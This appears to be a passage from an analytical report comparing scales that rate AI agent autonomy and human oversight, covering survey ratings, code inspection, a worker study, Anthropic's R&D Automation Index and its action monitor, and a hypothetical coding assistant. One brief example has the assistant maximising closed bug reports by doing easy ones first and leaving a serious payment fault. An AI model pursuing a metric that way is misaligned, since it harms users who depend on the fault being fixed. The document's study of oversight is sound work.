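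Zhao and colleagues rated 22 systems that use language models by what each had done in published evaluations, rather than by what its designers intended. They put fourteen at L1, six at L2, none at L3 and two at L4. They graded the evidence separately, on a scale from benchmark tests up to controlled comparisons in live services.

Neither L4 system had the strongest kind of evidence. Nissist, which carries out troubleshooting steps and passes unsupported ones to engineers, was tested in a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents. STRATUS, which can undo its own changes, was tested only on benchmarks. An older system, Narya, had stronger evidence from a fifteen-month comparison in live use, but it chose among only a few preventive actions.

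The definition of L3 may partly explain why no system appears at that level. An L3 system needs a new human decision to carry out an approved action. Without one, it can at most prepare the action, which is hard to distinguish from recommending it at L1. LLexus drafts repairs but leaves every change to a person, and the survey places it between L1 and L2.

L4 also requires people to define the permitted actions and have a kill switch, but the scale doesn't specify which people hold these powers.

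### Five ratings from the code

In the code inspection by Cihon and colleagues, raters give separate low, middle or high scores, rather than a single level, for actions, environment, the passing of work between agents, consultation with people and observability.

Eight of the ten applications examined got the highest autonomy score for actions because they could run arbitrary code, and seven got it for consultation because their agents could run without consulting anyone. GPT-Academic had the highest score for actions, environment and the passing of work between agents but always consulted its user, a difference that averaging its scores would hide.

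The method can't determine how much a consultation should count. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They say it may depend on which actions need approval.

Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how users and agents interact, a limit that Cihon and colleagues also acknowledge. But inspecting the code can reveal powers an agent hasn't yet used, which a log of past behaviour can't.

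### What workers say a task needs

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) considered the driving levels "AI-first" and wanted a scale centred on people. Their Human Agency Scale runs from H1, where an agent handles a task entirely on its own, to H5, where the agent can't function without continuous human involvement. At H3, person and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.

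US workers supplied most of the ratings, between January and May 2025. Each gave a short spoken interview about their job, then rated tasks from their occupation that they confirmed they knew. The researchers kept 1,500 of the 1,678 participants, in 104 occupations, after dropping occupations with fewer than ten respondents. The ratings covered 844 tasks. A group of 52 AI experts also rated what current agents could do, with at least two experts per task. The experts' agreement on the scale was only 0.511 out of a possible 1.

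H3 was the dominant level workers wanted in 45.2% of occupations. However, the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", a question about involvement rather than authority. A nurse might spend her shift describing symptoms to a system that then decides who sees a doctor. Although she decides nothing, she might well answer H5 because the system can't work without her.

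Shao and colleagues separately asked workers how much they wanted an AI to do each task for them completely. The average answer was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. Some workers spoke more directly about authority in the interviews, saying they wanted to keep control of decisions. The researchers counted that wish under concerns about AI lacking human qualities, so their published percentages don't show how common it was.

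### What "leads" means in Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop.

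At AL3, an AI can perform large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, the AI would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution without human involvement. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part Anthropic measured.

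A person still gives Claude the task when it "leads", so the term doesn't mean that Claude sets the direction of the research. The index mainly measures how much of the work Claude does and how closely people direct it. The 26% could therefore include both projects where a person approves every result and projects where nobody approves any.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. The index can miss decisions that people didn't write down, as can Anthropic's count of decisions in Claude Code. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk.

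Outsiders have little to compare the figure with. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could repeat a sample of the ratings by hand.

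Other figures from the same announcement indicate how much of the safety monitoring people do themselves. According to Mint, Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an online monitor checked their actions before execution and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and sent people about 50 cases a week, or roughly 220 a month. These figures don't include engineers' supervision of their own agents, but the monitoring software can veto an action, which AL4 doesn't record.

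### One coding assistant on three scales

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug that makes delivery dates appear a day late. The assistant plans the work, edits six files in a separate copy of the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect. It can't merge the change into the main code. A senior colleague reads the proposal and either merges it or sends it back.

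| Scale | Rating | What the rating depends on |
|---|---|---|
| User-role levels | L4 | It involved people only for the final approval; asking for advice on the way would make it L3 |
| Task tensor | Augmentation 8 or automation 4 | Whether the rater thinks the colleague or the assistant holds the decision rights |
| R&D Automation Index | AL4 | It did most of the task from one instruction; close direction by the developer would make it AL3 |

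The two level 4 ratings agree only by coincidence, because one depends on when the assistant involves people and the other on how much of the task it does. The merge step doesn't determine the user-role level. Feng and colleagues put GitHub's Copilot agent at L3 and Devin, another coding agent, at L4, although both can open changes for a person to merge. The tensor comes closest to describing the colleague's authority, but the rater has to know who holds the decision rights before using it. If the colleague can replace the fix with her own, augmentation 8 seems the better rating.

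The team might then change how it uses the assistant.

| Change | User-role levels | Task tensor | R&D Automation Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague merges every proposal unread | Still L4 | Same as before | Still AL4 |
| The assistant merges small fixes itself and reports them | Still L4 if it asks before consequential changes | Automation 6 for small fixes | Still AL4 if a person supervises |
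| The assistant chooses which bugs to fix | Unclear, because nobody requests each fix | Same as before | Still AL4, because a person merges |

All three changes give the assistant more influence over the code, but only the second clearly changes a rating, and only on the tensor. The first is a realistic risk for any team whose assistant writes code faster than people can read it. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

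### Rights the newer scales add and leave out

| Right | What the newer scales record |
|---|---|
| Set the objective and limits | Limits on conditions, environment or actions, in the driving levels, code inspection and service-operations levels; AL5 covers an AI that finds its own problem |
| Propose options | The number of options and who offers them, in the task tensor; who plans, in the user-role levels |
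| Choose | The formal decision-maker, in the task tensor |
| Approve or veto before execution | Approval in the user-role and service-operations levels; checks in both directions in the task tensor |
| Review and reverse afterwards | Logs in the user-role levels and code inspection; reversible actions in the service-operations levels |
| Change or withdraw the delegation | Taking back control in the driving and user-role levels; a kill switch in the service-operations levels |

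These scales give more detail than the ten levels and the four stages on what an agent may access, whether anyone can undo its actions and whether a machine can check a person. The service-operations survey also uses observed behaviour instead of the designer's intentions.

Its ratings still wouldn't show who sets the objective. Suppose the head of engineering tells the coding assistant to close as many bug reports as possible, and it starts with the easiest and leaves a serious payment-system fault until last. A customer-service manager would have told it to fix the payment fault first. The assistant's level is the same under either instruction. AL5 covers only the case where an AI finds the problem itself, and doesn't identify who chose the problem at lower levels. None of these scales identifies who chose the data and rewards used to train the assistant.

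The scales also treat withdrawing the delegation mostly as stopping the agent or taking over its work. But someone who can cancel one job may be unable to change the rules for the next. One company might let each developer switch the assistant from L4 back to L2. In another, only the vendor might control that setting, so a developer who objects could cancel today's job but would get an L4 assistant again tomorrow.
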